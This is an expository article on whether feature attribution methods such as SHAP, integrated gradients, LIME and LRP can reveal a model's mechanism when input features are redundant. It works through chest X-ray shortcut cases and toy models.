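# Whether feature attribution can identify the mechanism a model uses when predictive features are redundant

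## Why redundant inputs hide what a model does

Feature attribution methods explain an output of a trained model by giving each feature of the input a score for its contribution to that output. A model is a function containing numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the function's outputs match the known answers, or labels, in a collection of examples. Features are the parts of the input that an investigator can score or remove separately, such as the columns of a table, the pixels of an image, or the passages of a text.

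In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution for a model F and an input x = (x1, ..., xn) as a list of numbers (a1, ..., an), where ai is the contribution of xi to the prediction F(x) relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. For image models they suggest a black image, on the grounds that blaming a cause always involves a comparison with the case where the cause is missing.

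Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that attribution methods compute mathematical properties of the model's function, such as its sensitivity to tiny changes in a pixel, and that users then call the result "importance". People usually read a high score as a sign that the model uses the feature, but that reading needs a separate argument.

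Feature attributions are hardest to use as evidence of a model's mechanism when features are redundant, meaning that they share some or all of their information about the label, so one can substitute for another. Redundancy is a property of the data, not the model, so a model may use or ignore a feature whether or not it is redundant. *MinShap* (2026), a paper on feature selection, notes that a feature may contribute substantially to a prediction and still be redundant because other variables already contain its information.

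### A hospital mark in chest X-rays

Zhou and colleagues imagine a network trained on X-rays from a cancer centre, which stamps the time in the corner of each image, and a general hospital, which does not. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, so the stamp predicts cancer. The network could rely on the stamp, or on the medical signs alone, as a doctor would. A correct attribution should highlight the stamp only if the network relies on it.

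Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found something similar with real images in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Ranking images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each training hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, because knowing the hospital doesn't help when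 every image comes from the same one.

A heatmap for a network trained to identify the hospital highlighted the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the field of view. This does not establish that the pneumonia network relied on the token. Covering the token would not have removed the information about the hospital either, because the token was redundant with most of the rest of the image. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

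Zech and colleagues found better evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital an image came from when they set the disease rates themselves. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the trained network scored 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on images from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

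The problem persists. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists acquisition site, chest drains and left and right markers among the shortcuts that X-ray models have learned. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still treats reliance on hospital-specific markers as a risk for current systems.

### Six models that fit the same data

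Real images contain too many overlapping clues to reason about exactly, so a smaller example helps. Let x1 be 1 if the hospital mark is present and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be 1 if the lungs show signs of disease and 0 otherwise. Suppose both features equal the label in every training and test example. The data then contain only two inputs, (0,0) with label 0 and (1,1) with label 1. Here are six models of such data, with their outputs on all four possible inputs.

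| Model | Formula | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the mark only | x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: the lungs only | x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: the average | (x1 + x2)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: either suffices | min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E: both needed | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F: the mark doubled, minus the lungs | 2x1 − x2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

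All six models are right on every example, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. A larger data set of the same kind or a fresh test set would not help, because each new example repeats one of the two inputs on which the models agree. The data determine the outputs for only these two of the four possible inputs, so a model can output any numbers for the other two.

A linear model w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b must output 0 for the input (0,0) and 1 for (1,1), so b = 0 and w1 + w2 = 1. Nothing else constrains the weights. Models A, B, C and F have w1 = 1, 0, 0.5 and 2. In F, the lung signs have a weight of −1, so they count against disease even though they agree with the diagnosis in every recorded patient.

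The same thing happens in full-scale models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. It documents cases in vision, language, medical imaging and genomics where such predictors behave very differently once deployed. A related term, "the Rashomon effect", refers to the existence of many equally good models that rely on different features.

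The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) are off-distribution because the two features always agree in the data. We need both inputs to tell the six models apart. At (1,0), A and D both output 1, and B and E both output 0. The output at (0,1) then separates A from D and B from E.

An investigator can produce these inputs by ablation, which means removing or replacing a feature, or a component inside the model, and measuring the change in output. Starting from (1,1), with 0 as the baseline value for an absent feature, ablating x2 gives (1,0) and ablating x1 gives (0,1). Single ablations need care because removing either feature alone leaves model D's output at 1, even though removing both lowers it to 0. Zhou and colleagues make this point about a common test of attributions, which removes the top-scored features one after another. With a function like D, whichever feature is removed first will wrongly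 appear useless.

### Same outputs, different steps

Suppose somebody has filled in the whole table for a model and found the row of D. They know the model's outputs on all four inputs, but not how it computes them.

One program for D reads both features, adds them and caps the sum at 1. Another reads x1 first. If x1 is 1, it outputs 1 and stops; otherwise it reads x2 and outputs that. The two programs give the same output for every possible input, but for a patient with both the mark and the lung signs, only the adding program reads the lung signs. (Philosophers call the second arrangement preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise.) So two models can differ in whether they used the lung signs for this patient, even though no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

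The difference here is in the mechanism, the internal steps by which a model turns its input into its output. A neural network carries out these steps in layers of simple units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, holds that explaining a mechanism means showing both what information a model represents and how it transforms and combines that information across its layers.

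### Which evidence bears on which level

The example shows three levels at which a model can be described: its fit to the data, its input-output function (the output it gives for every possible input, including inputs that never occur), and its mechanism. Models that fit the data equally well can have different input-output functions, and models with the same function can use different mechanisms. Each level also requires its own kind of evidence.

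Accuracy on held-out examples is evidence of how well a model fits the data. An investigator can use it to conclude that the model belongs somewhere in the table above, but not where.

Evidence about which function a model computes has to come from inputs on which the candidate models disagree. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, created such inputs by swapping the markers that indicate left and right between two X-rays, one labelled positive for COVID-19 and one negative. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the output significantly less, so the editing itself probably didn't cause the shift. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) also use the X-ray watermark as an example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They recommend this general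 approach and say that once the question is concrete, repeatedly evaluating the model on altered inputs can outperform many elaborate attribution methods.

Most attribution scores also depend only on the function a model computes. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however different their implementations. They require an attribution method to give such networks identical scores, a property they call implementation invariance. Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies this requirement, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that the popular methods SHAP and SmoothGrad do too. The requirement is reasonable, since scores that vary with irrelevant implementation details would be hard to interpret. But it also prevents the scores from distinguishing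 between mechanisms that compute the same function. If one network adds its features and another checks one feature first, but their outputs always match, an invariant method must give both the same scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which pass a score back through the network layer by layer, do not satisfy the requirement because their scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. Their scores are therefore sensitive to the implementation, but this does not show that they describe it correctly.

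An investigator has to record or alter something inside the model to identify its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network of four noisy units with feedback connections to a chain without feedback. Setting the input and reading the output after a fixed delay gives the same statistics for both systems, so no number of these trials can distinguish them. By the paper's calculation, recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

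They also compared language models that perform a task equally well, which shows only that the models agree at the level of the data. Two models both recalled a set of facts with 100% accuracy, but one needed only two attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) to carry the answer, while the other needed three.

Looking inside the model is necessary but may not be enough. The calculation by He and colleagues concerns two fully specified systems, whereas someone studying a trained network rarely has so few candidates to consider. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute exclusive-or, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and then enumerated its possible explanations. They found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Two different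 algorithms also passed a test in which the experimenters altered internal values and checked that the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted. This is a toy network, and stricter criteria might reduce the number of explanations, but the result suggests that several mechanisms can pass the same internal test.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly grades claims on a six-level scale, though it uses "feature" to mean something a network represents internally rather than a part of its input. The claim that a network encodes some information ranks near the bottom. The claim that intervening on this information changes behaviour through the proposed pathway ranks higher, and the top level is an account that predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to construct it.

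### When the mark disappears

As long as the mark and the disease occur together, it makes no practical difference which of the six models a hospital has. It matters when one occurs without the other. A sick patient at a hospital without marks is the input (0,1). Models A and E miss the disease, F outputs −1, C is undecided, and B and D are right. A healthy patient whose image carries the mark is the input (1,0), and here both A and D raise a false alarm. D would therefore pass a check on unmarked images but still fail on marked images of healthy people. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that a feature that was predictive in training may become irrelevant or misleading on new data.

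Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, ran both checks on real chest X-rays with artificial watermarks, using a different symbol for each of five diagnoses. In the training images, the symbols matched the true diagnoses 81% of the time, were wrong 9% of the time, and were absent from the remaining 10%. The redundancy was strong but incomplete, so the network had some reason to learn the medical signs as well. The table shows the AUC averaged over the five diagnoses.

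| Test images | Network trained with watermarks | Network trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol on the positive cases | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| No symbol | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Symbol on the negative cases | 0.001 | 0.865 |

The two networks score almost the same on unmarked images, so testing only on those images would have revealed no problem. The score of 0.872 also shows that the watermark-trained network had learned more than the symbol, since a model like A would score 0.5 on images without symbols. Yet when Palepu and Beam computed integrated gradients for the watermark-trained network, it appeared to use the symbols exclusively on marked images. That may accurately describe what happened on those images, but it doesn't show how well the same network could do without the symbols.

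The three scores show that the network responds to both the symbol and the medical signs, and that it follows the symbol when they conflict. They don't show how it combines the two, because a weighted sum with a large weight on the symbol would produce this pattern, and so would a rule that uses the medical signs only when the symbol is absent.

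## Measuring the redundancy and choosing the question

The six models in the hospital example fit the same data because the mark and the lung signs never disagree. Real features usually disagree in some cases, and the number of those cases limits what an attribution can show about the model. It is therefore worth measuring how much the features overlap before computing any scores.

### How much the features overlap

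A simple check is to train a separate model to predict each feature from all the others. If a model predicts its feature almost perfectly, the other features can stand in for that one. Looking for correlated pairs is quicker but can miss redundancy that involves several features at once. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with two normally distributed features, X1 and X2, and a third that equals X1 times X2. If X1 and X2 are independent with mean zero, the third feature is uncorrelated with both, even though together they determine it exactly.

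That check leaves out the label. To find out how much a feature adds to the prediction of the label once we know the other features, we can use conditional mutual information. It builds on entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes/no label that splits the patients evenly has an entropy of 1 bit. For a label Y and two features:

- Mutual information, I(Y; X1) = H(Y) − H(Y | X1), is the uncertainty about Y that X1 removes by itself.
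- Conditional mutual information, I(Y; X1 | X2) = H(Y | X2) − H(Y | X1, X2), is the uncertainty that X1 removes when we already know X2.

Suppose half the patients are sick and the lung signs always match the diagnosis. The table compares a mark that also always matches the diagnosis with one that matches it in 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones.

| Information about the diagnosis, in bits | Mark always matches | Mark matches 90% of the time |
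|---|---|---|
| Mark by itself | 1 | 0.53 |
| Lung signs by themselves | 1 | 1 |
| Mark, when we know the lung signs | 0 | 0 |
| Lung signs, when we know the mark | 0 | 0.47 |

In the left column, each feature is a perfect predictor, so neither adds anything to the other. An informative feature can therefore have a conditional value of zero when something else in the data already carries its information.

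In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) turn this measure into an attribution score. They replace the label with the model's output and compare each feature with a small set of related features, called its neighbourhood. The score is 2U/(U + J), where U is the information about the output that the feature adds to its neighbourhood, and J is the information that the two carry together. The score is 0 when the feature adds nothing and 1 when the neighbourhood carries no information on its own.

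With the 90% mark, this score can distinguish models A and B because the mark and lung signs disagree in 10% of patients. Model A outputs the mark, so the mark scores 0.64 and the lung signs score 0. Model B outputs the lung signs, so the scores are reversed. If the mark always matched the lung signs, both features would score 0 for each model, even the feature that the model uses.

Sengupta and colleagues study the approach to this limit with a redundant proxy, X2 = αX1 + √(1 − α²)·Z, where Z is independent noise. X2 is pure noise when α = 0 and an exact copy of X1 when α = 1. The output is X1 + 0.5·X3 plus a little noise, and does not use X2. X2 adds no information about the output beyond X1, so it scores 0 for every α. But its mutual information with the output grows with α, so a measure that scores each feature separately would give X2 increasing credit.

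The score of X1 falls at the same time, although the output still depends on it just as much. Putting numbers into the formula gives X1 a score of 1 at α = 0, 0.45 at α = 0.9, 0.07 at α = 0.99, and 0 when X2 is an exact copy of X1.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that statistical dependence alone cannot identify the "original" among exact duplicates. They list three ways to handle this: scoring the duplicates as a group, using outside knowledge, or applying an asymmetric rule for neighbourhoods. An asymmetric rule would include X1 in the neighbourhood of X2 but leave X2 out of the neighbourhood of X1. If X1's neighbourhood contained nothing else, X1 would score 1 and X2 would score 0. But swapping the two features in the rule would swap their scores, so the investigator must already know which feature is the original to choose the right rule.

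Near-copies of a feature can also change how the features are ranked. In a simulation of household electricity use, Sengupta and colleagues added between 5 and 40 slightly noisy copies of the main driver and measured how much the ranking of the four original drivers changed, on a scale from 0 (the same order) to 2 (the reverse order). With 10 or more copies, the ranking by their own score changed by about 0.5 and the ranking by plain mutual information by about 1.3. With 5 copies, however, the ranking by their own score still changed by 0.47, while the mutual information ranking stayed the same. The sizes of the scores changed about equally under the two methods for every number of copies.

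Estimation adds further uncertainty. When Sengupta and colleagues computed their score with two different estimators of mutual information, the two top-ten feature lists overlapped by only 0.40 on average, where 1 would mean identical lists. I(Y; X1 | X2) also gets harder to estimate as more features take the place of X2. An estimate near zero is a good reason to suspect redundancy, but a small positive value is weak evidence against it.

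### Three questions about importance

A hospital that wants to know whether the mark is "important" could mean several things:

- Does this model's output depend on the mark?
- How informative is the mark about the diagnosis?
- Does the mark cause the disease?

For model A, with a mark that always matches, the answers differ. The output depends on the mark, not the lung signs. The two features are equally informative about the diagnosis, whether or not anyone trains a model. Neither causes the disease, since a hospital adds the mark and the disease causes the lung signs.

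*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) builds on work by Janzing and colleagues that distinguishes a feature in the world from the number fed into a model. Painting a mark onto an X-ray changes the model's input and may change its prediction, but it doesn't affect the patient's health. Experiments on the inputs can therefore show what affects the prediction without any knowledge of causal relationships in patients, but finding out what affects the disease requires that knowledge, from experiments or from medicine.

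People often use one set of scores for all three purposes. This does less harm when the features are independent, because a feature the model ignores cannot receive credit that belongs to one it uses. When features are redundant, people have to choose which purpose the scores will serve, as the Shapley value shows.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who worked together. For feature attribution, the players are the features and the payoff v(S) is the output we expect from the model when we know only the features in the set S. We begin with no features known, reveal them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected output. The size of each change depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. With n features, the score of feature i is

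φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

φ1 = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. The Shapley value is the only way to divide this total that gives interchangeable players equal scores, gives nothing to a player who never changes v, and adds each player's scores when two games are added together. These properties are attractive, but they do not determine how to compute v(S) for a model that needs a value for every feature, including the ones we are treating as unknown.

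There are two common ways to fill in the missing features. The interventional version draws them from the data without regard to the features we kept. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the features we kept:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(xS, Xrest) ], with Xrest drawn independently of xS.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | XS = xS ].

The interventional version is also called marginal, and the conditional version observational. A program that uses SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, may compute either one. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP, one of the best-known SHAP algorithms, starts from the conditional definition but assumes independent features when it estimates the values, so in effect it computes the interventional version.

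Model A outputs x1, the mark. Suppose half the labels are 1 and both features always match the label. The model's average output is then 0.5, and its output for a patient at (1,1) is 1. The explanation of that output divides the difference, 0.5, between the two features.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known, v(∅) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mark known, v({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| Lung signs known, v({2}) | 0.5 | 1 |
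| Both known, v({1,2}) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the mark, φ1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score of the lung signs, φ2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The whole difference comes from the row where we know only the lung signs. The interventional version keeps x2 = 1 and fills in the mark as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected output stays at 0.5. The conditional version fills in the mark based on its distribution among patients with lung signs. All of these patients have the mark, so the expected output rises to 1, and the method credits the lung signs for a prediction that the model made without using them.

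The other five models all receive the same conditional scores, 0.25 and 0.25. The conditional version evaluates a model only at (0,0) and (1,1), where the six models agree, so every v(S) is the same for all of them, and no computation on these values can distinguish the models. The lung signs receive a positive score even in model F, which counts them as evidence against disease.

The interventional version also evaluates the models at (1,0) and (0,1). It gives scores of 0 and 0.5 for model B and 1 and −0.5 for model F. These scores match how the two models' outputs depend on the features, but models C, D and E still all have scores of 0.25 and 0.25.

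Perfect redundancy is the extreme case, and credit moves gradually on the way there. Rozenfeld works out the conditional scores for a linear model β1·x1 + β2·x2, plus a constant, whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The score of the first feature is

φ1 = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)(β2·x1 − β1·x2),

and the score of the second follows by swapping the subscripts. A model that uses only x1, with a weight of 1, gives the unused x2 a score of (ρ/2)·x2. At the input (1,1) with a correlation of 0.8, x1 scores 0.6 and x2 scores 0.4. The interventional scores are 1 and 0 at any correlation.

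### Which version to use

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the application. They call interventional scores "true to the model" because a feature the model never uses always gets zero, and conditional scores "true to the data" because they spread credit among features that carry the same information.

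Chen and colleagues show the difference between the interventional and conditional versions with a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). The interventional version gave BMI no credit. The conditional version gave it some because BMI correlates with features the model does use, and the scores of those features went down. Chen and colleagues say this could help detect bias, since a model may rely indirectly on a sensitive feature that its builders removed. They also note that a plain correlation analysis could find the features that stand in for the removed one.

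They chose lending as an application where the model itself matters. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of the top features to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also the change from setting the feature to its average. The experiment confirms that the interventional score measures the effect of changing one input, but it doesn't show that a real applicant could change one feature and leave the related ones alone.

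Their example for being true to the data uses real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others zero weight. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by interventional scores, because a gene with zero weight in the lasso could still have a nonzero conditional score.

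The conditional scores are useful as a shortlist for further testing, but they do not identify causes, because a gene that merely correlates with one of the 40 also receives credit. Chen and colleagues also found a faster way to spread credit among correlated features. Elastic net, a linear model related to the lasso, divides its weights among such features, and its interventional scores recovered about as many true genes as the lasso's conditional scores. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

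Kumar and colleagues are less willing to accept either version. One of their objections to the conditional version is that its scores depend on how many copies of a feature the investigator includes. Suppose a model outputs 1 only for patients who are over 65 and carry the hospital mark, and that these two conditions are independent and each holds for half the patients. For a patient who meets both, age and the mark each get a conditional score of 0.375. Now add a hospital code that always matches the mark and that the model ignores. By their formula, age rises to 0.417, while the mark and the code get 0.167 each. The model hasn't changed, but age now looks two and a half times as important as the mark. Even together, the mark and the code get only 0.333, less than the mark's original score.

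Kumar and colleagues describe two audits for discrimination, one that counts a perfect stand-in for a sensitive feature as a separate feature and one that does not. The audits would produce different numbers for what is effectively the same model. One remedy they discuss averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a feature known to derive from another gets no credit. Like the asymmetric neighbourhood rule, this requires the investigator to have knowledge from outside the data, and they consider the sensitivity to that knowledge a serious limitation.

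Kumar and colleagues object to the interventional version because it evaluates the model on off-distribution inputs. The scores of 0.5 and 0 for model A, for example, depend partly on its outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). A model has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs there may have nothing to do with how it handles real patients. They also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attacker builds a model that discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the scores make the model look fair.

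Rozenfeld defends the interventional version on causal grounds. Fixing some inputs and drawing the rest independently is the same as intervening on the model's inputs, which is what we want if we are asking how the model produced its output. He regards bad extrapolation as a practical problem that one can often reduce. His objection to the conditional version is more fundamental. With two features, he shows, the conditional score is the average of the scores we would get if the first feature drove the second, or the reverse. For model A, the lung signs would score 0.5 if they caused the mark and 0 if the mark caused them. Their conditional score is the average, 0.25, although neither causes the other.

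That is a strong argument against using conditional scores to explain how a model works. It is weaker against Chen and colleagues' use of them in the gene experiment, which aimed to find informative genes, because a correlated gene is informative whether or not it causes anything.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, accept that the conditional version can give two correlated features similar scores when the model depends on only one, and that the interventional version can be manipulated. Their method, ManifoldShap, is meant to avoid both problems by intervening on the features but discarding any resulting input outside the region where the data lie.

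This should help when features overlap only partly, since the data then contain some inputs that separate them, but it cannot help when the features are perfectly redundant. If we fix the lung signs at 1 and fill in the mark at random, we have to discard the input (0,1) and keep (1,1). The expected output is then 1, as in the conditional version, and the scores for model A are again 0.25 and 0.25. Any method that stays within the data will give the same result for all six models. Separating them requires off-distribution inputs, so the answer describes a model's behaviour on patients it may never be used on.

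### Features that help only by cancelling noise

The choice between explaining the model and explaining the data also underlies a dispute about suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical link to the label, but it helps a model cancel noise in another feature. The standard example comes from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). Let z be 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. The features are x1 = z + η and x2 = η, where η is noise. A linear model with weights 1 and −1 outputs x1 − x2 = z and is always right.

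Suppose x1 is the brightness of the lungs in an X-ray and x2 is the brightness of an empty corner. Disease brightens the lungs, while a long exposure brightens both the lungs and the corner. If the exposure is equally likely to be long (η = 1) or short (η = −1), regardless of disease, there are four kinds of patient, depending on disease and exposure.

| Patient | Lungs, x1 | Corner, x2 | Output, x1 − x2 |
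|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, long exposure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick, short exposure | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy, long exposure | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, short exposure | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The corner alone carries 0 bits of information about the disease. The lungs carry half a bit, because their brightness determines the diagnosis in only two of the four cases. Once we know the lungs' brightness, the corner adds the remaining half bit. A feature's conditional mutual information can therefore exceed its unconditional mutual information, whereas it is lower when features are redundant.

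The interventional Shapley scores are x1 for the lungs and −x2 for the corner. For the sick patient with a short exposure, the lungs score 0 and the corner scores 1, so an empty corner of the image gets all the credit for a correct diagnosis. Conditional Shapley scores still have this problem, since they give this patient's lungs and corner 0.5 each.

Wilming and colleagues consider such scores an error. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and a suppressor is not. A doctor who saw the corner highlighted might conclude that it contained a sign of disease, or might lose trust in a model that was working perfectly. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for several common methods on a version of this problem with normally distributed noise. The weights of the best possible classifier, the loss from deleting a feature, and the loss from shuffling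 its values all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. Scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output gave the suppressor a score of zero.

The opposing view is that the model does use the corner, because raising x2 by 1 while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by 1. Without the corner, the best possible accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Chen and colleagues don't discuss suppressors, but their account of being true to the model leads to the same conclusion, because the output depends on the corner. A score of zero would also hide the risk that the model will start making mistakes if a new scanner crops the corner or fills it with black.

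The disagreement is mostly about which question to ask, since nobody disputes that the output depends on the corner or that the corner alone is uninformative about the disease. If the question is which features a model relies on, a non-zero score for the corner is correct, and the mistake is treating that score as evidence about the disease. The definition that Wilming and colleagues adopt also gives little guidance about redundant features. It rules out credit for features with no link to the label, but in the hospital example the mark and the lung signs are both perfectly linked to it. The definition therefore allows a high score for the lung signs in model A, even though the model ignores them.

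### Must redundant features score alike?

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, February 2026) proposes consistency under redundancy as one of four requirements for reliable attributions. Their motivating example is a temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, where adding the second column should not change which factor looks important. They write that as two features become perfectly redundant, "their attributions should converge", and they criticise SHAP and integrated gradients for often violating this property.

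For model A, the interventional scores are 0.5 for the mark and 0 for the lung signs. These scores describe the model correctly, since changing the lung signs never changes its output, but they fail the requirement of equal scores. The conditional scores, 0.25 for each feature, meet it. An investigator who preferred the method with equal scores would therefore conclude that model A uses a feature it ignores, and would get the same scores for model B.

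It makes sense to require equal scores from a measure of how informative features are, because exact copies carry the same information about the label. Equal scores are also correct for a model like C, which gives both features the same weight. But requiring them in general assumes that models treat redundant features alike, and the attribution was meant to test whether this model does.

The formal version of the requirement differs from the statement about convergence. It requires the distance between two sets of scores to shrink to zero as the redundancy approaches perfection. To get the first set, we score all the features and then delete the redundant feature's score. To get the second, we merge the two features before scoring. Sengupta and colleagues' merging rule also adds the redundant part of the deleted feature to the one that remains, but the simplest case, where one recorded value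 feeds both inputs, is enough to try the idea on model A.

After merging, model A has a single feature, which scores 0.5. If we treat the lung signs as the redundant copy and delete their score, the interventional version leaves 0.5 for the mark and passes the formal test. If we treat the mark as the copy, it leaves 0 for the lung signs and fails. Its result therefore depends on which of two identical columns the investigator calls the copy. The conditional version leaves 0.25 and fails either way, although it passes the test of equal scores.

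The evidence for the requirement is also weaker than it looks. Sengupta and colleagues prove that attributions become perfectly reliable as redundancy approaches its limit, but they assume that the method already satisfies the merging condition. Their own MCIR score shows no instability of any kind in their benchmark, but a note explains that this holds by construction. Under the definition in *MCIR*, even this stability depends on the neighbourhoods. If two exact copies were in each other's neighbourhoods, both would score 0, but the merged feature would have no neighbours left and would score 1.

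They acknowledge that a method that returns the same scores for every input would be rated perfectly reliable while explaining nothing, and conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Model A shows that equal scores for redundant features are not necessary either when the question is what a model's output depends on.

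## What each attribution method returns for redundant features

The interventional and conditional Shapley values differ only in how they fill in missing features, but this changed the score of model A's unused lung signs from 0 to 0.25. Other attribution methods differ in more ways. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort them by five choices: how to define the output when only some features are known, which baseline to use, which path to take from the baseline to the input, how to generate altered inputs, and which rule to use to pass scores back through a network. They conclude that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions, because every method makes at least one of these choices.

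The six models in the hospital example are small enough to show the effects of the choices by hand. We explain each model's output for a patient with both the hospital mark and the lung signs, (1,1), relative to a baseline with neither, (0,0). All six models output 1 for this patient and 0 for the baseline, so the difference to explain is 1. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs.

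Each cell in the table gives the score of the mark and then the score of the lung signs.

| Method | A: mark only | B: lungs only | C: average | D: either suffices | E: both needed | F: mark doubled, minus lungs | Models with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | none |
| Gradient times input | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | none |
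| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 | C, D, E |
| Occlusion | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | none |
| Baseline Shapley | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 | C, D, E |
| LIME, equal weights | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 | C, D, E |
| LIME, nearby inputs weighted more | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.67 | 2, −1 | none |
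| DeepLIFT | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 | C, D, E |
| LRP, basic rule | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | none |
| LRP, positive rule | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 or 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | A and F; C and E, sometimes with D |

DeepLIFT and LRP can only be applied to a network, so the table treats A, B, C and F as single weighted sums and E as one unit, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Model D has two entries in the last row because two networks that both compute it get different scores.

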